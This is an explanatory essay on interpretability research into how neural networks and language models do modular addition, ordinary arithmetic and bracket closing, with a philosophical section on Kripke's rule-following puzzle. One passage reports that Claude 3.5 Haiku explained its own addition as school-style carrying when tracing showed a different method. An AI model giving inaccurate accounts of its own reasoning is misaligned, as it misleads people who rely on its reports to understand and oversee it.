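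Later researchers have questioned whether the Clock and the Pizza are different mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone leaves several possibilities. In the networks, each circle similarly narrows the answer to a group of neighbours, such as 9, 17 and 25 on the circle with frequency 14, and the circles together single out one number. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

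Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They found that the neurons in both received essentially the same input, the sum of two points on a circle, which is the Pizza's method up to a factor of two. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. If they are right, the published account of how these networks add angles was wrong at a central step, even though it closely fitted the networks' scores and passed its ablation tests.

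In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had already found that the distinction between the Clock and Pizza methods is blurred. In the Pizza network they studied most closely, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the final scores, while the Pizza formula explained only 86%. Many neurons also responded weakly at twice their main frequency, which compensated for the Pizza method's weakness on pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle.

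Some of the disagreement is about how detailed a description should be. In all these networks, each circle may well narrow the possibilities until one answer remains. But that description isn't detailed enough to predict which sums a network will get wrong after losing two of its circles, and the networks that Zhong and colleagues compared differed in this respect.

### From a mechanism to a proof

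Ablation tests a description by disturbing the network in a particular way. A more demanding test is to use the description to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, for a simpler task than modular addition. Their networks had to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

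A single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest number dominates. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks and wrote 102 kinds of proof, each with a computer program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights.

The most direct proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, which is nearly 17 million. A shorter proof checks only certain simple sequences, which contain at most three different numbers. If a one-layer network of this type is right on those, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. Still shorter proofs use the fact that the head attends more to larger numbers to treat many small numbers as a single case.

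| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The networks were equally accurate in all three cases, and only the guarantee became weaker. Checking the simple sequences takes about four million times less computation than trying everything and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures an explanation's quality by the tightness of the guarantee, which indicates accuracy, and the shortness of the proof, which indicates simplicity. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs relying on the same simplification, the guarantee tended to be tighter for the networks that the simplification described better.

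Small unexplained errors were the main difficulty in the proofs. A proof must hold whatever the unexplained parts of a network do, so Gross and colleagues in effect gave those parts the most harmful values possible, which they compare to an ablation that uses the worst value instead of zero or an average. The head's preference for larger numbers comes from multiplying several matrices (tables of weights). The product has one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the rest does little harm. But when they simplified each matrix separately, they had to allow for the small errors all combining in the worst way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up in practice. This is a serious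 obstacle for larger models, where errors could compound across many layers.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a task closer to modular addition. The networks had to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. There are 120 reorderings, and so 14,400 pairs. The method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but only 0% for about half. On inspection, many of the networks with a 0% guarantee did not fit the proposed mechanism, so the failed proofs had exposed a gap in the explanation.

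Ablation-style tests were worse at exposing such gaps. An earlier team had proposed a different mechanism for these networks and supported it with interventions. Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network where that mechanism could not be correct. When they turned the earlier explanation into a proof, the proof guaranteed nothing for any network. They don't treat the failed proof as a refutation, because a proof can also fail when its author makes needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

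For modular addition itself, Yip and colleagues proved something narrower. Earlier researchers had checked what the feed-forward layer of a Pizza network computes by running it on every input, but they had not explained how the layer computes it. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. The exact area is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), the score that the network needs. The estimate was off by only 3–5%, but without trying every input, they could prove only that the error stayed below a limit of 48–70%, depending on the circle. This proof limits the error in one part of the network and does not guarantee that the network's answers are correct.

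### Why not try every sum

A computer can run the network on all 12,769 sums in moments. For the reordering task, the clever proof took 0.75 seconds and trying every input took 2.2 seconds. Exhaustive testing shows how well the network performs on the whole task, without any need to know the mechanism. It also shows that the network did more than memorize its training pairs, because the network correctly answers pairs it never saw in training.

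This objection is right about the intact network's answers, but the mechanism also explains them. It accounts for the use of several circles and the long delay before test accuracy rose, which a list of 12,769 correct answers does not. It also supports claims about dispositions, such as how a network would behave if it were altered. Suppose an engineer wanted to shrink two networks by deleting some of their circles. Both would get a perfect score on exhaustive tests beforehand, but the engineer could predict from the Pizza formula that one of them would have trouble with nearly opposite numbers after the deletion.

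A stronger test would use inputs that are not in the list. A researcher could bypass the number tokens and give the network the angles that would correspond to 7.5 and 0.5. If the network adds angles, 8 should get the highest score. There would be no particular reason to expect that if the network looked up sums in a stored table.

The mechanism does not extend the network's ability to larger numbers. The network has one input token for each number from 0 to 112, so nobody can even ask it to add 200 and 5. Paper lets people multiply numbers too large to handle in their heads, but extra memory would not help this network, which would need a new token and a suitable vector for every new number. (Large language models can at least represent larger numbers, because they read them as strings of digits.)

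Even within its range, the network agrees with ordinary addition only when the sum is below 113, which is true of 6,441 pairs, or about half. The evidence supports the claim that it can add any two of its numbers modulo 113, but not the broader claim that it can add.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more radical doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, called "quus":

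x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both plus and quus. If you meant quus, you should have answered 5. The sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

Kripke had two objections to the obvious reply that you are disposed to say 125, not 5. Your dispositions are finite, because some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. They also include mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit is disposed to give wrong answers, and if dispositions determined the rule, those answers would be correct by definition.

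*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses Kripke's puzzle to argue that no model based only on finite past uses can capture what a word means. The modular-addition network shows that learning from finite examples can still work well. Its 3,800 training pairs were compatible with an enormous number of functions, including one that gave 5 for every pair outside the training set. It learned the intended function because weight decay favoured the rotation mechanism over memorization. This explains how the network came to give its answers, but it does not settle Kripke's question of what makes one rule, and not another, the rule it follows.

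The network's dispositions answer much of that question for the numbers it can take as input, because all of them can be inspected. For 68 + 57, a network that has learned the task gives 12 (125 − 113), whereas quus would give 5. The sceptic can still propose functions that differ from addition modulo 113 only when a number is larger than 112. One of these gives 5 in all those cases, and the network's answers fit it as well as they fit addition modulo 113.

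One reply to Kripke appeals to idealized dispositions, meaning what you would say with unlimited time and memory and no slips. Kripke objected that nobody knows what a person with a vastly larger brain would say. If we stipulate that the enlarged person would still follow the rule you meant, we have assumed the answer. The same problem arises for the network, because nothing in it determines the right way to extend it to a new number. To find out what it would do with 200, someone must add a token for 200 and choose its vector. The network will add 200 correctly modulo 113 if they place the vector at the same angles as 87, which is 200 − 113, but will follow some other rule if they place it elsewhere. Training the new token would not avoid this choice, because the trainer would have to decide which answers count as correct.

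Another reply is that the mechanism, rather than the list of answers, determines the rule. Kripke considered this reply for calculating machines and objected that a real machine is also finite and can break down, and that only its designer's intentions determine what counts as a breakdown. The reply is stronger for this network, at least within its range, because an exception like the one in quus would need a component that detects large numbers and overrides the usual result, and researchers can look for one. The rotation mechanism treats all 113 numbers alike, which is a good reason to describe the network as following one simple rule rather than thousands of separate ones. But the same weights could equally well calculate positions on a wheel with 113 notches, and the tokens stand for numbers only because people assigned them that way.

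Mistakes are the harder test. Just before its test accuracy jumped, the network still got most of the test pairs wrong. If we described it by its dispositions at that point, we would say it computed a strange function that matched addition on the training pairs and almost nowhere else. The mechanism allows a more attractive description, in which the network was beginning to add but memorized answers interfered. This description meets part of the standard set for human errors, because removing the other frequencies improved performance without further training.

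The sceptic can object that researchers knew which frequencies to keep only because they had seen the finished network add correctly, so they used the rule to decide what counted as interference. The researchers could answer this by identifying the mechanism in a snapshot taken before the jump, without looking at the right answers or at later snapshots. That might have been difficult, because Nanda and colleagues found that the concentration of the weights on a few frequencies rose sharply only in the final phase, when the mistakes were already disappearing.

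## Ordinary addition in large language models: many partial rules

The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied had to learn only modular addition. A large language model learns ordinary addition from whatever sums appear in its training text, and the methods researchers have found inside such models are less tidy. On one account, the model has thousands of narrow rules instead of a single procedure for adding. Each rule applies to some sums, and together they usually favour the right answer. Whether a model like this is competent at addition depends on the range of sums its rules cover.

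### Thousands of neurons with narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the open models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They used bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300, and searched for the circuit on prompts the model answered correctly. These models treat a short number as one token, so they must produce the whole answer in one step.

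In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the network compute the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four basic operations. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those later layers were enough to keep faithfulness high.

To find out what these neurons do, the researchers recorded each one's activity for every pair of numbers and plotted it on a grid. Many of the grids showed a pattern that a person could recognize, such as:

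- **A range.** One neuron is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those answers.
- **A remainder.** Another is active when a number leaves 2 after division by 5.
- **A digit pattern.** Another favours answers with a 5 in the tens place.
- **Equal numbers.** Some neurons respond when the two numbers are the same, and in subtraction they favour 0.

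A neuron counted as following a rule if more than about 60% of the prompts that activated it most matched the rule. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. No single rule is enough to answer "226 − 68", but many rules together make 158 the most likely answer.

Ablation supports this account. When Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts the rule covered, and by less on other prompts. Silencing neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy far more than silencing equally many neurons whose rules did not apply. The list of rules is less certain because, as the researchers acknowledge, they drew it up by looking for patterns that made sense to them.

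### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a single method instead. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, the models represent each number by its position on a line, which tracks its size, and on four circles, where a full turn takes 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. The nine coordinates of a number a are a itself and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for each of the four periods T.

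To add two numbers, the model adds their positions on each circle, much as in the Clock method for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the positions as fractions of a turn are:

| Steps in a full turn | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 |

The last column gives the position of 95 on every circle.

The evidence that models use the helix is good. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with one number changed, then inserted a vector for the original number built only from the nine coordinates. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's own vector for that number. In GPT-J, attention heads bring both helices to the final position, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible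 answers.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices. It suggests that the model uses the trigonometric identities of the Clock method, but later work on modular addition disputed this step even in much smaller networks. The helix for the sum also had less effect on the answers of Llama3.1-8B, which probably uses other methods as well.

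### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to reproduce the activity of the model's neurons using units that are easier to interpret, called features. They then followed the features that led to the answer and tested the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

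The model works on the sum along two paths at once. One path estimates its size by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives about 92. The other handles only the last digits and uses a memorized table, in which 6 and 9 give 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model does not need a separate carrying step, because the estimate and the last digit together determine the answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

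When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation and found the same two paths as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas its way of adding emerged as training adjusted the weights to predict the next token.

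The reply describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, but probably not the way the model did it. So a model's explanation is weak evidence about its method, and a false explanation is no evidence that the model cannot add. The mismatch is not certain, though, because the tracing could have missed a carrying step. It gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captures a small part of what happens.

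### Where the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized sums, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that they use an algorithm. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement.

Many of these findings are compatible, because researchers may describe the same neurons either as separate rules or as waves. A neuron that responds to a remainder after division by 5 could depend on the circle with five steps. A rule about the last digit could depend on the circle with ten steps, and a rule about a range could depend on the line and the circle with a hundred. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are divided in a similar way, with one handling size and the other the last digit.

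The accounts conflict about whether the model ever represents the sum as a single value that later neurons use. A neuron cannot respond to answers between 150 and 180 unless something has already calculated the answer at least roughly. In the helix account, earlier layers do this calculation once for all the later neurons. If each neuron instead applied its own rule to the two original numbers, the model would have no general addition step. For GPT-J, the evidence favours a shared value, because inserting only the helix for the sum at the final position considerably raised the score of the right answer. The evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B, so the two models may differ.

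Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, offer a possible link between the accounts. They found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, and could change one digit of a model's answer by intervening on the group for that digit. Narrow rules organized by digit would look more like a procedure than an unordered collection of rules. In 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* still described a unified explanation as an open problem.

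### Whether a different method still counts as adding

Millière and Rathkopf judge competence by how general a model's solution is. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the tendency to treat any substantial difference from the human method as evidence that the solution lacks generality. Denying that Claude 3.5 Haiku could add because it did not carry the 1 would be an example of this mistake.

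A collection of partial rules is more general than a table of memorized sums but less general than an algorithm for addition. A table would need 90,601 entries (301 × 301) to cover every sum of two numbers from 0 to 300. Llama3-8B gets 97% of these sums right, and about 3,200 neurons, whose rules each cover many sums, do most of the computation. But a rule about answers between 150 and 180 is useless for a sum in the millions, so success with small numbers does not show that the model can add large ones.

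The feature that adds 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku also becomes active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In one citation of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of volume 36. Counting from 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore uses the same feature even when it has not been asked to add, which is good evidence of flexibility.

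Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, studied five models and found similar circuits for arithmetic written in digits and in words, such as "two times one plus three". The circuits differed when the model had to spell out the same expression without calculating it. The circuits thus seem to depend more on the calculation than on how it is written.

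*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared how three Llama models handle arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and word problems. Many of the important neurons were the same in all three formats, but accuracy could differ greatly. On 2,520 multiplication problems, Llama-3.2-1B got 21% right in symbols, 48% as word problems and 73% in code. A test using only symbols would have badly underestimated its ability to multiply.

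They then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions in Llama-3-8B, whereas copying random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit and not from separate circuits. However, the copied activity comes from layers where the answer is already becoming readable, so copying it may give the model the answer. The experiment shows that the model can express the answer in the second format, but not that it could have worked it out there. The 73% in code is better evidence of ability, because the model produced those answers without any copied activity.

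### Longer numbers and a third number

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right with numbers below 100. They told the model to output only a number, and found that such instructions helped considerably. Nikankin and colleagues, who gave no instructions, found that it got only 23% right with numbers up to 300. The lower accuracy could therefore come from the larger numbers, the lack of instructions or both.

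Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test in *The Shape of Addition*. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, 10,000 problems of adding three ten-digit numbers. There are nearly 10³⁰ such problems, so the model cannot have memorized more than a tiny fraction of them. It still got about 86% of the digits right, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its method therefore works on much more than small sums, although an error rate of 14% per digit would make most complete answers wrong.

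The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to anticipate what will carry over from the columns to the right. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential, and rounds it down to a whole number. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 251 + 398, the tens column adds up to 18 and the units column to 16, which gives

carry potential = 18/10 + 16/100 = 1.96

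The correct carry is 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7. But a slight overestimate would push the carry to 2 and the digit to 8. If the last number were 358 instead of 398, the carry potential would be 1.56, and a small error would not change the carry.

Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate is off by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The probability of a wrong carry is then

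P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the part of the carry potential after the decimal point and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. They estimated σ at about 0.05. With that value, the error rate would be about 21% for a carry potential of 1.96 and practically zero for 1.56. The measured rates of off-by-one errors did rise sharply near whole numbers and fall in between, and the formula accounted for 80% of their variation.

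### What the mistakes reveal

A wrong answer alone seldom shows whether a model made an error in a general addition procedure or relied on partial rules. Errors in a general procedure should occur at its difficult steps, whichever numbers are involved, while mistakes from partial rules should cluster on problems the rules don't cover.

Qwen3-4B's mistakes look like slips in a general procedure. Wen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the column sum and the carry from the model's activity, then combined the two readings into a digit, which was correct 86.7% of the time. Replacing the carry reading with the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the column sum reading with the true sum raised it only to 90.5%. The model mostly adds the columns correctly and has more trouble with the carry.

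This does not fully meet the three conditions for setting errors aside. The errors have the predicted pattern, but the researchers estimated the noise from those same errors, so the estimate is not independent evidence. When they used their classifiers to detect and correct inconsistent answers, accuracy also rose only slightly, from 86.3% to 89.6% of digits. An imprecise estimate of the carry may be part of the method. If so, the failures near whole numbers reflect a real limit on what the model can do in a single step, like the LSTM's limited store for grammatical number.

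Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant evidence that GPT-J's addition errors come from failing to carry the 1, although many look that way. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. A person who wrote 85 for 36 + 59 would probably have forgotten to carry. If GPT-J's errors had the same cause, answers that were 10 too low should have been especially common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, but they were not significantly more common.

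The helix suggests a better explanation, which is that the model represents the sum correctly but sometimes misreads it. The numbers 85, 95 and 105 have the same positions on the circles with 2, 5 and 10 steps. Each differs from the next only on the line and by a tenth of a turn on the largest circle, so a model that reads the helix imprecisely will confuse them. GPT-J is also slightly biased toward smaller numbers, which would explain why it more often answers 10 too low than 10 too high.

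Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Llama3-8B fails on prompts for which it lacks rules. They compared 50 prompts that it answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, not fewer as the researchers had expected, but the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. The rules were therefore present but did not favour the right answer strongly enough. The sample was small and came from the range in which the researchers had found the rules, so it is weak evidence about larger numbers, where rules tied to a range must eventually stop applying.

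None of these results shows a model failing because a sum falls outside the ranges its rules cover. Researchers could look for such failures by listing a model's range rules, predicting which sums just outside those ranges it will get wrong, and checking whether it does worse on them than on equally difficult sums nearby.

### Written working and calculators

The models in these experiments date from 2021 to 2025 and most are small, so their error rates do not describe the best models of late 2026. The experiments also required an immediate answer, but in practice a model can usually write out a long sum in steps or run a short program.

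Millière and Rathkopf point out that a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces a token, and that each token it writes lets it do more. This helps with long sums because the model can start from the right and write down each carry instead of having to anticipate it. Each step then involves only a few small numbers, which partial rules handle well. A model that works this way actually follows the school method that Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have used for 36 + 59.

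By their standard, success with written steps still counts as evidence of competence. Running a program is different because the computer does the adding. A correct answer then shows that the model recognized the problem and passed on the right numbers, but not whether the network itself can add them.

Training can also teach a model to carry without written steps by leaving room for the carry in the answer. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to multiply four-digit numbers with a space before each digit of the answer. The model used the position of each space to represent the carry into the next digit. According to the paper, large language models lack a systematic carry because their training data never required one. If so, they have no hidden ability to carry that adding spaces to a prompt could reveal, and they would need further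 training to learn it.

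## Closing brackets: a correct mechanism overridden by faulty ones

Programmers often nest one function call inside another, as in "print(str(454))", and they must close every bracket they open. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on unfinished lines of code that needed one to four closing brackets. The models ranged from 124 million to about 7 billion parameters (trained weights). Five of the seven almost never closed four brackets correctly. Rai and colleagues concluded that the models contain sound mechanisms for choosing the number of brackets, but that less reliable mechanisms outweigh them. If so, the models are more competent than their answers suggest.

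### The task and the scores

Each prompt consisted of a comment, such as "print the string 454", and an unfinished line of code, such as "print(str(str(454", which should be completed with ")))". The function "str" turns a number into text, and applying it again changes nothing, so the repeats only add brackets. Prompts of the same type differed only in the number, which ranged from 100 to 999. Each model has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so it had to pick the right token in one step.

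| Model | One bracket | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Activation patching cannot explain a score of 0%, because it starts from prompts that the model answers correctly. Rai and colleagues instead examined individual attention heads and feed-forward neurons with the logit lens. This technique multiplies a component's output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. The resulting scores show which tokens the component promotes. A component counted as correct on a prompt if its output gave the right bracket token a score at least as high as the other three.

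One head in CodeLlama-7b was correct almost every time on all four types of prompt, while the whole model averaged 96%. The head's test was easier because it only had to choose among four tokens, while the model chose from its entire vocabulary. No other component in any of the models reached 70% on all four types. Rai and colleagues called a mechanism sound if it reached 70% on at least two types. Four of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL and seven of the 1,024 in CodeLlama met this standard.

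Most components were much less selective. One neuron in CodeLlama, for example, promotes the tokens for three and four brackets when its activity is positive and the token for one bracket when it is negative. Its activity averaged 1.29 on four-bracket prompts and −1.04 on one-bracket prompts, so it helps on both kinds of prompt. But it cannot raise the score for four brackets without also raising the score for three. Rai and colleagues call this "noisy promotion". They found no component that reliably promoted a token only when that token was right.

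### Strengthening the reliable heads

If sound mechanisms exist but have too little influence, strengthening them should correct the errors. Rai and colleagues ranked the components by how many types of prompt they handled well, and then by how consistently they promoted the right token. They multiplied the top-ranked components' outputs by a number between 1.1 and 2. This is a form of steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs to change its output.

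Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on all four types of prompt, except GPT-2 small, which still did badly on four brackets. Strengthening neurons had much less effect. On three brackets, strengthening 60 neurons did nothing for GPT-2 XL, whereas strengthening five heads corrected every error.

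Steering did little harm to general coding ability where Rai and colleagues could measure it with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Strengthening 20 heads lowered CodeLlama's score from 30.5% to 29.9% and raised Pythia's from 10.4% to 11.0%, a difference of one problem in each case. Llama2-7b improved from 11.6% to 17.1%. With up to 60 heads, CodeLlama and Pythia lost between 1 and 1.5 percentage points. The GPT-2 models solved none of the problems before steering, so HumanEval cannot show whether steering harmed them.

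Strengthening a head can reduce accuracy even when the head matters to the task. In GPT-2 medium, strengthening the ten top-ranked heads produced nearly perfect accuracy on four brackets. When the researchers also strengthened five heads that circuit discovery had picked out at earlier positions in the prompt, accuracy fell to 4%. Those heads probably pass information to other components, which may not work properly when the signal is too strong.

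### Whether interference explains the errors

The three conditions for setting errors aside apply here too: independent evidence of the interference, recovery without it, and a matching pattern of errors.

The independent evidence that faulty mechanisms override a correct one is weak. Rai and colleagues measured how components affect token scores directly rather than inferring it from the model's mistakes. But a model's token scores are roughly the sum of its components' contributions, so whenever the model picks a wrong token, at least one component must have contributed more to that token's score than to the right one's. This would be true even of a model that could not match brackets. To show that particular components cause the errors, researchers could ablate them and see whether the errors stop, but Rai and colleagues only strengthened the reliable components.

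The recovery is much more impressive because Rai and colleagues strengthened the same heads on every prompt, whatever the right answer was. Pushing the model towards "))))" would have helped on prompts that needed four brackets and ruined the other three types, so the strengthened heads must together distinguish the types. Steering also cannot produce just any ability. On arithmetic, it improved Pythia-6.9b from 14% to 35% on multiplication, but GPT-2 XL got 0% of additions right before and after.

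The pattern of errors fits this account less well. If sound mechanisms determine success, a model with more heads that can handle four brackets should do better on four brackets. But GPT-2 XL has more than a dozen such heads and scored 0%, while Pythia-6.9b has two and scored 83%. The faulty components in GPT-2 XL may be stronger, but supporting that explanation requires a measure of their strength that predicts which model will fail. It is also unclear why steering helped GPT-2 medium but not GPT-2 small, which has as many four-bracket heads and whose top-ranked heads promote the right tokens about as reliably. Rai and colleagues attribute the difference to an unexplored factor.

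### Whether steering reveals or creates an ability

The prompts make it hard to tell what the strengthened heads are doing. Prompts with more brackets are also longer and contain "str" more times, so a head could choose the right token by recognizing one of four templates, without tracking which brackets are still open. CodeLlama's best head attends mainly to the name of the first function, and the most general head in GPT-2 XL attends to an opening bracket that still needs closing. This is consistent with tracking, but also with merely looking for opening brackets, because none of the prompts closes a bracket before the end.

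Rai and colleagues also used labelled answers to choose the heads. Each template has only one right answer, so four labelled prompts would contain all the answers. Steering did not add those answers to the heads, because a head had to favour the right token before steering to be chosen. The labels determined which heads to rely on. GPT-2 XL may have lacked a way to make that choice itself, and choosing between conflicting signals is arguably part of the ability to close brackets.

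*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability "latent" if prompting or steering can bring it out, and "absent" if the model needs training to acquire it. The bracket experiment is hard to classify this way, because multiplying a head's output by 1.5 has exactly the same effect as multiplying the weights that produce that output by 1.5. Since labelled examples determined which weights to change and by how much, the procedure resembles a very small amount of training.

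An experiment could separate these possibilities as follows:

1. Choose the heads and the multiplier using only prompts that need one, two or three brackets, and then keep them fixed.
2. Test the steered model on four brackets and on varied code in which some brackets are already closed. For example, "print(max(len(a), len(b" opens four brackets but needs only three more to close them.
3. Repeat the whole procedure with a false answer key, which gives two brackets where one is right and one where two are right.

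Success on the varied code would be good evidence that the heads track nesting. Success on the original templates alone would support only a claim about performance on those templates. The false key tests how much the labels contribute. If the model could be steered to follow the false key as easily as the true one, steering would be creating the behaviour rather than revealing it.

### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

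Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent model fail. The task may impose demands unrelated to the capacity under test, the model may have too little computation available, or one mechanism may interfere with another.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared two ways of testing whether a model distinguishes "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". The first checks which sentence the model gives a higher probability. The second shows the model both sentences and asks it to answer 1 or 2 for which is better English. Across six models, comparing probabilities nearly always gave better results. Answering the question requires the model to understand it and report a judgement, which are demands unrelated to grammar, so a wrong answer does not show that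 the model lacks the grammatical distinction.

Hu and Levy suggest treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its replies to prompts as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that language models have no such distinction because, unlike people, they can't use extra time and resources to recover from a mistake. That argument is hard to maintain for models that solve a problem only when they can write out intermediate steps.

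Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, repeated the comparison with 13 open models. (Millière and Rathkopf credit them with the example about the child, which comes from the earlier paper.) The gap between the two methods was generally larger in smaller models, and larger in one model early in training than later. An unsuitable test can therefore make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Hu and Frank also distinguish a task's demands from its difficulty. Larger numbers make an addition test harder, but turning the sums into word problems adds a demand that has little to do with addition.

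They also compared producing an answer with choosing from a list, a difference that affects the bracket experiment too. A fair comparison between GPT-2 XL and its heads would give the whole model the same choice of four tokens. If the model then ranked the right token first, its mistakes would come from competition with other tokens in the vocabulary rather than from faulty mechanisms for counting brackets.

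*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) offers a way to measure how prerequisite skills affect a model's performance on a task. It compares the model's normal success rate with its success rates when given correct results for the prerequisite steps and when given false ones. In the bracket task, researchers could state in the prompt how many brackets are open. A model that failed without this count but succeeded with it would have trouble counting brackets, not writing them.

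To illustrate limited computation, Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can process its internal state repeatedly before it answers, without writing anything. In one problem, someone put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was "too big", and the model had to fill in the missing word. With the same prompt and weights, it favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

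Rai and colleagues propose interference as the factor. Millière and Rathkopf compare it to what happens when a bilingual child does badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language intrude. They also cite the memorized answers that hurt the modular-addition network's performance until it discarded them.

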